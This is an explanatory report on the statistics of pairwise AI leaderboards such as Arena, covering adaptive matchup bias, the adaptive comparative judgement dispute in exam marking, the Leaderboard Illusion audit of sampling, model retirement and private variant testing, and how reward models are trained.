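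Not every volunteer has a real task or reads carefully. The greetings and questions about "strawberry" that Jung and colleagues found on Arena look more like tests of the models than real requests. *compar:IA* warns that some visitors to the French government's platform may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers. In RSI Arena's first round, 23% of votes failed the checks, which mainly tested whether the voter had had time to read both answers, but voters passed 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was deliberately off-topic. In HUMAINE, a language model warned participants who made little effort, and researchers removed fewer than 1.6% of them. The 23% and 1.6% figures aren't comparable, because the checks were different and the first figure is a share of votes while the second is a share of people.

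A volunteer study can also limit people's choice of prompts. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, asked Danish-speaking volunteers to compare unnamed models on at least three prompts from a pool of 100, each based on a popular use of AI. A Bradley–Terry ranking of 18 models from 477 responses correlated at about 0.8 with the models' results on a separate Danish benchmark. This suggests that volunteers can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they can order the top models correctly, because a bias of 20 or 30 points would barely change the correlation among models that differ widely in ability.

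## What goes wrong when matchups are chosen from earlier results?

In *adaptive scheduling*, a platform uses earlier results to choose which two models each volunteer sees. This gets more information from each vote, but when votes are few, it also exaggerates the differences between models and makes their scores look more reliable than they are.

### Why near-equals make good opponents

A vote is most informative when its result is hardest to predict. One vote between evenly matched models gives almost as much information as three in which one model wins 90% of the time. The scheduler has to use the votes so far to estimate which models are evenly matched.

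Pairing competitors of similar strength can help more when the field is widely spread, and student essays can differ enormously. On Arena's text ranking in late November, a match between the leader and a model 222 points below it still gave 68% as much information as an even match, so closer pairing would have helped less. Pairing only neighbours also makes the comparison graph resemble a chain, where errors add up between distant models.

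Chiang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule for Chatbot Arena in 2024. It calculates how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about each pair's win rate, and draws pairs in proportion to that reduction:

chance of drawing pair a ∝ σ_a/√n_a − σ_a/√(n_a + 1)

Here n_a is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ_a is the estimated spread of a single vote's result. If two pairs have the same spread but one has 100 votes and the other has 400, the rule is about eight times as likely to draw the first. It therefore mainly favors pairs with few votes, and depends less on how close the two scores are.

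In the paper's test, estimating the win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random draws and 4,400 with the rule, so random drawing needed 54% more. For the Bradley–Terry scores, which decide the ranking, random drawing needed only 5% more. The rule was a proposal, and the test doesn't show that the site ever used it to choose battles.

### Why the fit still works in large samples

Choosing opponents by their results might seem certain to corrupt the scores. In large samples it doesn't, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is true and the scheduler uses only recorded results. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show why by splitting the probability of a whole tournament into parts:

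P(tournament) = Π p_ij^(c_ij) × P(first pairings) × Π_r P(pairings in round r | earlier results)

Here c_ij is the number of times i beat j. Only the first part contains the scores. Given the earlier results, the probability of the scheduler's next choice doesn't depend on the true scores, so the other parts don't affect which scores fit best. The same votes would therefore give the same scores whether the pairings were adaptive or random. In missing-data terms, the unplayed matches are missing at random.

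The argument fails if the scheduler also uses unrecorded information that affects who wins. For example, a site might send coding prompts to certain pairs without recording them. Two identical models that were compared with a third on different mixes of prompts would then again appear to differ in quality.

### Why small samples exaggerate the differences

The same votes give the same scores under any schedule, but an adaptive rule makes some sets of votes more likely than others. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and a scheduler keeps matching them until A wins once. A's recorded win rate is 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time, 33% an eighth of the time, and so on. The average is 69%, although the true rate is 50%. If the matchups stopped after A's 100th win instead, the average would be about 50.25%. Hamilton and Tawn use this kind of stopping rule as an analogy for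 adaptive tournaments, where the bias is harder to see because the scores have no simple formula.

In a tournament, bias spreads through the opponents because a competitor's fitted score is roughly their average score plus the log-odds of its own win rate. For example, an essay that wins 15 of 20 comparisons has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. It scores about 1.1 if its opponents were chosen at random, with scores averaging zero, and about 2.1 if they were chosen adaptively, with scores averaging 1.0. The higher score is correct if the adaptively chosen opponents are as good as their scores suggest. If some of them scored well through early luck, the essay's score is inflated too, and so are the scores of the essays it is compared with next.

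Hamilton and Tawn simulated tournaments of 100 essays over 20 rounds. The essays' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 *logits*, the natural unit of Bradley–Terry scores (one logit is about 174 rating points). Some tournaments paired essays at random, and others used a Swiss system, which pairs essays with similar numbers of wins so far. Four standard adjustments for small samples all kept the bias low when pairing was random. With Swiss pairing, strong essays scored too high and weak ones too low, and only one of the four adjustments brought the spread of scores close to the true value.

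### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

Examiners met this problem before AI leaderboards existed. In *comparative judgement*, they choose the better of two pieces of student work instead of giving marks, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into scores. Alastair Pollitt devised the adaptive version for a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) gives an insider's history of the method. In the project's main trial, 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios after comparing fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. The software used Swiss pairing for four rounds, then paired portfolios about 0.67 logits apart, which means the stronger one had odds of about 2 to 1. Such a comparison gives about 90% as much information as an even match.

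The trial's headline result was its *scale separation reliability*, which is meant to be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = (V − E) / V

V is the variance of the fitted scores, and E is the average of their squared standard errors. In the trial, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Both values are high for so few comparisons. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, cite a review in which comparative judgement typically needed 37 comparisons per piece of work to reach 0.90. Pollitt's method seemed to reach 0.94 after about 13.

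Reliability can be inflated because V is calculated from the fitted scores. If adaptive scheduling spreads those scores too far apart, V rises and so does the reliability. If the true standard deviation in the portfolio trial had been 1.5 logits instead of about 3, the same standard errors would have given a reliability of 0.80. Matching near-equals also reduces E, which is a real gain in precision but raises the reliability further.

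Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed the inflation of reliability by simulation in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive scheduling can produce reliability values above 0.8 even when the judgements are random. The correct value in that case is zero, because no essay is better than any other.

Pollitt replied that Bramley's simulations didn't represent real judging. Real examiners do agree far more than coin tosses, so the random case can't show how large the inflation was in practice. But Pollitt took the spread of quality for the new simulations from earlier adaptive studies, which was circular because Bramley had argued that those studies exaggerated the spread.

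Real data settled most of the question. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) had two separate groups of examiners rank the same 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group used adaptive pairing and the other used random pairing. The adaptive group also compared almost every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which gave a check on the adaptive scores. The table combines the final reliability figures with the spreads that Hamilton and Tawn quote.

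| Pairing | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of scores (logits) | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97 |
| Random | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |

Fitting all the judgements together gave a standard deviation of 1.52 logits, so the adaptive scores were spread about three times too widely. Correcting the scale with the 20 fully compared essays lowered the adaptive reliability from 0.97 to 0.84, which means that error accounted for about 16% of the variation rather than 3%. (The conference version gave slightly lower figures of 0.82 for the corrected reliability and 0.70 for random pairing.) As another sign of trouble, Hamilton and Tawn point out that the adaptive judgements alone gave a higher reliability than the full set, which had twice as many comparisons per essay.

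The corrected 0.84 is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have been more efficient. However, the scores from random pairing agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another essay by the same pupil. The two groups had different judges, so a small difference in either direction could be due to the judges rather than the pairing.

According to Kimbell, the International Baccalaureate, an exam board, found a similar problem when it had two teams rank the same essays adaptively. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variation had reflected quality that both teams recognised, the correlation should have been about 0.95. In two mathematics studies with the same software, the reliability was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so reliability isn't always inflated this much.

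Digital Assess, the company behind the software, accepted the criticism. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, recommended in 2018 that opponents be at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart. They also advised ignoring the reliability figure until round 15 with the smaller gap, or round 12 with the larger one. This change loses much of the benefit of adaptive pairing. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the stronger essay wins 82% of comparisons at a gap of 1.5 logits and 92% at 2.5. These comparisons provide 60% and 28%, respectively, of the information from an even match. Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that the 1.5-logit gap was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth the effort when random pairing gives a secure result with a few more rounds. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, had already stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

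### Why the usual corrections fall short

Likelihood fits tend to exaggerate differences between models in small samples, even when matchups are fixed in advance. A standard remedy is David Firth's 1993 method, which adds a term to the fit that cancels the largest part of this bias. The term is calculated from the information in the whole set of comparisons.

The calculation assumes that the schedule carries no information about the scores. This is true of a schedule fixed in advance or drawn at random. Under adaptive scheduling, it is true only of the first round, because every later pairing depends on who won earlier comparisons. A correct version of Firth's term would have to average over all the schedules the rule might have produced, and that average generally can't be calculated. Using the actual schedule in the formula instead gives poor results. The table shows how much Hamilton and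 Tawn could reduce the spread of the GCSE scores with different adjustments.

| Adjustment | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite value | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The ε-adjustment, which No More Marking uses, pulls each essay's number of wins towards half of its comparisons. This does little under adaptive pairing, because even the best essay is compared with essays near its own level and wins only slightly more than half the time. The α-adjustment works better because it uses each essay's predicted chance of beating each of the others, including those it was never compared with. It is like giving both essays in every possible pair a small fraction of a win over each other. But the right value of α depends on how strongly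 the scheduler favours close matches, and α = 0.5 seems to compress the randomly paired scores too much.

Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose measuring the bias instead of guessing it, by replaying the tournament on a computer:

1. Fit scores to the real judgements.
2. Treat those scores as the truth and simulate a new tournament. Keep the real first-round pairings, but let the scheduling rule choose later pairings from the simulated results.
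3. Fit scores to the simulated tournament, and repeat the process (they used 40 repetitions).
4. For each essay, subtract the original score from the average simulated score. This difference estimates the bias.
5. Subtract the estimated bias from the original score.

For example, if an essay's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the tournament adds about 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. This is a form of *bootstrap*, a method that estimates error by simulating new data from a fitted model. In the Swiss tournaments, the correction reduced the bias almost to zero, regardless of the distribution of true scores or the adjustment used to produce the original scores. The simulated scores also provide a margin of error that accounts for the scheduling.

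The bootstrap requires knowing the exact rule used to schedule comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the essays from the GCSE study because the specification of that study's adaptive algorithm is unavailable. Their evidence for the method comes from simulations in which the Bradley–Terry model was true. For adaptive data without a known rule, they tentatively suggest α = 0.5.

### Choosing matchups for AI agents

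Adaptive scheduling is also attractive for testing AI agents, because each test can be expensive. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods for choosing tests and ranking agents. At every step, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores, and updates its ranking. One trial simulated results for eight players of 57 Atari games, using the published average and spread of each player's scores. The error measure was the share of player pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 steps.

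Elo ratings, fitted to all the results so far, had an average error of 1.1%. The lowest error, 0.8%, came from Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to reduce the number of results that contradict the ranking. Ranking by average score had an error of 26%, although it had done best on artificial data whose tasks ranked the agents in mostly the same order. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is a consistently reliable choice.

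The benchmark mainly compares ranking formulas, since most of the methods, including Elo, picked their pairs uniformly at random. Four methods in the Atari trial chose agents adaptively, and they had four of the five largest errors. They also used different formulas from the rest, so the choice of agents may not be the cause. Choosing tasks adaptively looked more promising. When the order of the agents differed greatly between tasks, the method with the lowest error was one that picked a small, representative set of tasks. The benchmark measures only the order of the agents, so it would not detect scores that are in the right order but too far apart.

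### Does the inflation matter on a large leaderboard?

The inflation is probably negligible for models with thousands of votes. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per piece of student work, while the five Arena models listed earlier had between 4,255 and 84,109 votes each. The main part of the small-sample bias in a likelihood fit is inversely proportional to the number of votes. The excess spread in the GCSE study was about 200% at 14 comparisons per essay, so by this scaling it would be about 0.7% at 4,255 votes and 0.1% at 28,856. An excess of 0.7% would stretch a 15-point lead by 0.1 points, compared with the leader's margin of error of 10 points.

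This calculation is rough because 14 comparisons are too few for the large-sample rule to hold exactly. But the answer would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 for the stretch to match the margin. At 100 votes per model, the same calculation gives an excess of about 30%. Adaptive scheduling could therefore distort rankings in a small arena or for a rarely used language.

Choosing matchups from earlier results is less risky for a new model on a large leaderboard than for a new essay, because most of the model's opponents already have precise scores that its lucky or unlucky early results can barely change. Verhavert and colleagues make adaptive judging of essays safe in a similar way. They first score a reference set with non-adaptive pairing and fix those scores, then compare each new essay only with members of the set. In a real assessment and in simulations, this method needed fewer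 comparisons than non-adaptive pairing without spreading the scores too far apart. Computerised exams similarly choose questions whose difficulty has already been established with earlier students.

More votes will not fix the problem if the Bradley–Terry model is false, because the ranking then depends on the schedule of matchups, as it did for rock, paper and scissors. If the scheduler favours close matches, a model's rank depends mostly on its results against models ranked near it. Early votes help determine which models those are, so different early votes could lead to a different ranking, no matter how many votes follow.

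## How uneven are the matchups on Arena, and does it matter?

Arena has acknowledged that it shows some models far more often than others. This unevenness alone probably moves scores by only a few rating points. Private testing can have a larger effect, because it lets a developer try several versions of a model on the site and choose which one to release.

Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 audit of Arena. It draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its lead authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies the audit describes as favoured. They started the work after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. The co-authors include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

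### How often Arena draws each model

Arena's public data left out unreleased models, so the researchers collected their own data. Between January and March 2025, a script started 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day, and prompted each model to identify itself. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script didn't affect the ranking.

The researchers then calculated the share of each day's battles in which each model appeared. For each provider, they reported the highest share that any of its models reached on any day with at least 100 battles. The table gives six of these maximums, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

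| Provider | Model and date | Battles | Maximum daily rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (unreleased), 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview, 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 25–44% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (unreleased), 28 February | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Meta | "gaia" (unreleased), 19 March | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 13–25% |
| Cohere | "grapefruit-polar-bear" (unreleased), 21 February | 18 of 165 | 10.9% | 7–17% |
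| Reka | "margherita-plain" (unreleased), 9 March | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

Comparing maximums exaggerates the differences because the highest of many noisy daily figures tends to be too high, and Google, with 25 models in the data, had more chances at a high figure than Reka, with one. Noise can't account for a tenfold gap, but these figures are for peak days rather than typical ones. GPT-4.5's peak came one day after 27 February, the date in its name.

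The audit's longer-run figures are less extreme. It estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data up to April 2025 and Google's received 19.2%. In total, the 119 proprietary models received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download under a licence with some restrictions, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The average proprietary model therefore got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one.

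LMArena confirms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user's experience. It adds that the biggest labs often have several of the best models.

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, uneven matchups mainly make scores less precise for the models that Arena seldom shows. A model with a tenth as many battles as another has a margin of error about three times as wide, but its score isn't biased.

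If the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly true, the models that appear most often also get too much influence over everyone else's score. GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the script started on 28 February. The other models filled 166 places in those battles, 34 of them opposite GPT-4.5, so they met it in about a fifth of their battles. Xing estimated that the typical misfit for a pair of models was about 15 rating points, and a fifth of that suggests an effect of about 3 points on another model's score. The effect on a published score should be smaller, because most of its votes come from less lopsided days and Arena's reweighting removes some of the imbalance.

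### How many models has Arena retired?

Arena also stops showing older models. Its public code listed 47 retired models in 2025, while *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 205 that the site had "silently deprecated". That label covers every model that averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

At least nine of the listed models must be among the 205, because the two groups would otherwise total 252 models and the audit covers only 243. Probably nearly all of the listed models are, since a retired model gets no battles. That would leave about 158 models that dropped out without notice, more than three times the number on the official list.

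According to the audit, Arena had openly or silently retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The rate for proprietary models is about 8 percentage points, or 1.8 standard errors, lower than the rate for all the others. A rule that ignored licences could produce this gap by chance.

Arena's rule for retiring models was hard to check. Once a model had 3,000 votes, Arena could retire it if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. According to the audit, the "and/or" leaves the test unclear, and price is an odd criterion when many of the models are free to use on the site.

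Private testing also contributes to silent retirement. Arena gives new models more battles, and unreleased variants count as new. The site collects a limited number of votes each day, so a large batch of variants leaves fewer votes for public models.

### What happens to the scores when models leave?

The audit simulates two ways in which retirement could distort a ranking. In the first, the mix of prompts changes after a model leaves. Four models play 1,000 battles, mostly on one task, followed by 1,000 more in which a second task gradually takes over. In one version all four models stay throughout, and in the other Arena retires model D halfway. The table shows the win rates the researchers assumed, counting a tie as half a win.

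| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Retiring D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C. A simplified version of the simulation shows why. In this version, the first half uses only task 1, the second half uses only task 2, and all available pairs meet equally often. The order is A, B, D, C if D stays throughout, but B, A, C, D if D is retired after the first half. Retiring D means it misses task 2, where it is much stronger. B and C avoid heavy losses against D, and A misses some easy wins.

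This shows that the harm is possible, but the assumed win rates are extreme. B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20%, a change of 622 rating points, nearly three times the gap between Arena's leader and the small model Granite 4.1 8B. Real prompt mixes also change more slowly. According to the audit, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model were 50 points stronger in those languages than in English, and Arena had retired it in April 2023, its score would be about 10 points lower than the January 2025 mix would give it.

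The second simulation breaks the comparison graph by letting only some pairs of models meet. Seven models with known ratings between 1000 and 1450 play 2,000 battles, with no ties. The fitted order matches the true one when every pair can meet, but puts the four weakest models in the wrong order when only some pairs can. The researchers fitted the ratings with Arena's own code, which produced a full ranking in both cases.

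The result follows because votes can't determine the gap between groups of models when no votes link them. The audit concludes only that Arena's graph could split this way, not that it has. For a split to happen, Arena would have to replace nearly all its models at once, because earlier votes stay in the fit and new models are normally compared with some that have already been compared with the old ones. If ten models linked two generations, each with 3,000 evenly split votes against each side, the margin of error for the gap between the generations would be only about 6 points.

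### Why the best of several scores is too high

Arena lets providers test unreleased models under code names. The researchers identified 27 such models from Meta in early 2025, shortly before Llama 4's release, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers relied on the models' answers when a script asked who had trained them, so some attributions may be wrong, and 14 models remained unidentified. Arena itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025.

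If a provider tests several variants of a model and releases only the one with the best result, the published score can be too high even if every vote was fair. The other scores are missing not at random, because whether a score is published depends on how high it is.

Each measured score is the variant's true score plus a random error. If a provider tests N identical variants, the one with the highest score is the luckiest. On average, its measured score exceeds its true score by the standard error of a single score (about 347/√n points for n votes) times a factor that grows slowly with N. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

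| Identical variants tested | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The audit's appendix estimates that picking the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, inflates the score by 17.7 points on average. That estimate uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 variants; a more accurate factor gives about 14. LMArena puts the gain at about 11. Counting ties as half a win may explain part of the remaining difference, because it makes scores less noisy. If 30% of the votes were ties, for example, the average gain would be about 12. The audit and LMArena are therefore only a few points apart on identical variants.

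Fresh votes shrink the excess. After release, the provider can no longer choose among scores, so new votes are unbiased. If Arena pools them with the test votes, the remaining excess is

excess × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

A 14-point excess from 3,000 test votes falls to 7 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000. LMArena is right that this effect fades, but new models often lead the ranking before they have many votes. The leader in late November 2026 was 7 points ahead with 4,255 votes. Picking the best of ten identical variants would add about 8 points to the score of a model with that many votes, if all the votes came from the test.

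### Is picking the best variant a bias?

Companies usually test variants that differ in their training, and some are better than others. The large numbers in the dispute come from these differences in quality.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different gains for its main simulation of unequal variants. One passage reports about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another passage and the appendix report about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both be right for the same group of variants, because the gain should grow with the number tested. The variants' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Neither gain appears in the abstract published at the AI conference NeurIPS or in the text of the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues presented there.

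*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, objects that the simulation only draws numbers from a bell curve and that its result is "entirely driven" by the chosen spread. The objection is sound, and neither gain was measured on Arena.

The more important question is how much of such a gain is false. The audit's appendix gives an example with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a true standard deviation of 20 points. It puts the gain at about 56 points, calls it bias, and points out that it doesn't vanish with more votes. With the exact factor, the average gain is 47 points. It splits according to the two sources of variation:

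real share of the gain = true variance / (true variance + error variance) = 400 / (400 + 40) ≈ 91%

About 43 of the 47 points are therefore real, meaning the chosen variant would keep them no matter how many new votes it received, and only about 4 are luck. LMArena makes this argument in its reply, saying that a good benchmark should help providers find their best models.

But "best" here means best for Arena's voters and prompts. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the site. If half of the true variance between variants came from features that only Arena's voters reward, about 21 of the 43 points would disappear for any other target population, and new votes on Arena would never show this.

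Llama 4 shows how far a company can take this. Meta submitted a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which reached second place but was not the version people could download. In an April 2025 statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The votes may have measured the experimental version correctly, but many readers would have assumed the score applied to the downloadable one.

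### Two tests on the real site

In March 2025, Cohere's researchers submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without saying that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the two intervals overlap widely. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, and identical copies of a model would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena is right that this is ordinary noise. It also complained that the audit originally left out the intervals, which a later version includes.

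The audit calls the test conservative, and the test shows how selection works. Publishing only the higher score would have put the model 8.5 points above the average of the two, and ahead of four competitors, with no improvement in quality. But the two copies can't show how common or large such gains are among other providers. Their margins of error suggest that each had only about 1,000 votes.

The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. This supports the view that choosing between unequal variants matters more than luck.

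### Where the audit and Arena disagree

Both sides agree that Arena shows some models much more often than others, but they disagree about whether it should. According to the audit, Arena committed to a consistent rate for all models in a December 2024 policy, and the site also didn't seem to be using the adaptive rule its own developers had proposed in 2024. The first complaint, that Arena broke its commitment, could be justified even if the uneven rates barely affect the scores.

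LMArena disputes part of the audit's account of who may test models privately. According to the audit, Arena let only a few preferred providers test many variants, and no academic laboratory tested any during the months the audit covers. LMArena replies that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that larger laboratories submit more because they build more. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

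Both accounts could be true if smaller providers didn't know what they could ask for. In its reply, LMArena cites a policy on unreleased models that it published in March 2024. But it also promises that a future version will "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one didn't. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena says it tries to meet all requests "within our capacity". Without a record of requests and refusals, outsiders can't tell whether LMArena treated providers' requests equally.

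LMArena and the audit disagree about open models' share of the data mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena rejects the claim that the share is 8.8% and puts it at 40.9%. The audit's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The two totals may still measure slightly different things, since LMArena elsewhere says that over 40% of battles "include an open model", and each battle has two models.

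Willison objects that a provider can test several variants of a model and release whichever scored highest. LMArena did not answer this objection in its first replies on social media. It had said that its policy stops providers from reporting their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison would like each top-ranked model to carry a note giving the number of variants its maker tested and the scores of those it didn't release.

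### Practice on Arena's prompts

More battles also give a provider more data to learn from. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt Arena's visitors send to that model. When a third party hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the votes involving that model.

The prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Cohere received 197,217 single-turn conversations between November 2024 and April 2025, and on average about 20% of each month's conversations were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

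To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of its training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

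| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself. A language model judge may also score the style of Arena answers more highly than people do. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that training on one site's prompts helps most on that site.

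The Bradley–Terry fit would still be correct despite this effect, because a model trained on Arena's prompts does win more votes there. Its score is misleading only for readers whose prompts differ from Arena's. Reweighting the matchups cannot remove the effect, because the uneven schedule has changed the models themselves.

Deliberate vote manipulation is a separate threat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) presents defences against it, developed with Arena's engineers.

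### What Arena's rules say now

The audit ended with five requests. Arena has clearly adopted one of them in its current policy.

| Request in the audit | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | A provider may withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares the results with it privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants, as far as the system allows |
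| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded, or worse and more expensive than several others |
| Favour pairs whose results are most uncertain | Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules. In that policy, LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from 1 July 2025. Under the current policy, it promises only a fraction of the data, so outsiders may no longer be able to reproduce the scores or count how many battles each pair of models has had.

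Arena's description of its sampling has also become vaguer. The 30 April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of the adjustments. The current version mentions only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Sampling is still far from even. In November 2026, the leading model went a week without a new vote.

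Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models. Up to 80% may therefore involve a private model, which readers can't look up.

Other rules reduce the selection problem but don't remove it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the score will appear. A company that wants a score listed before the model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena marks scores from votes on the unreleased model as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have arrived.

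The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. If a model already had 3,000 test votes, adding 2,000 fresh ones would leave 60% of the original excess in its pooled score. The policy also allows a test to end after as few as 1,000 votes, when luck affects the score more. It doesn't require providers or Arena to publish the number of variants tested, so readers can't estimate the excess.

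No later outside study seems to have repeated the audit's measurements, so the best evidence on sampling rates and private variants dates from early 2025, when Arena had about 3 million votes.

### Arena as a company

Arena now sells services to the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which gives model developers and other businesses detailed performance analyses based on visitors' feedback. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. In October, investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

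When Arena announced the investment, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was starting to fill that role. None of the sources shows that paying customers get better treatment in the public ranking. But the commercial relationship gives Arena a reason to keep large developers satisfied, and its rules let it decide how often to show a model, when to retire it, and how many variants to accept, all of which matter to those developers. In 2025, a critic could attribute uneven treatment to a small academic team struggling to keep up with demand, but Arena now has enough revenue to publish its sampling rates and a count of private tests.

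Arena's votes now also affect automated rankings. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company introduced AutoEvals in July 2026 to rank AI models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

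## Do reward models inherit the same bias?

Reward models can inherit the same bias, because developers fit them with the same formula to votes on a limited set of answers. If all raters shared one set of preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model, an uneven choice of answers would mainly make the rewards less precise. Theorems show that when raters disagree, the choice of answers can change which one gets the highest reward, though the most alarming theorems concern specially constructed cases. Experiments show that the source of the answers affects the finished language model, but few test the reward model itself.

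### How developers train a reward model

The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions and samples two or more answers from it for each prompt. Annotators, who are usually paid, choose the better answer in each pair. The developer then adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the votes:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

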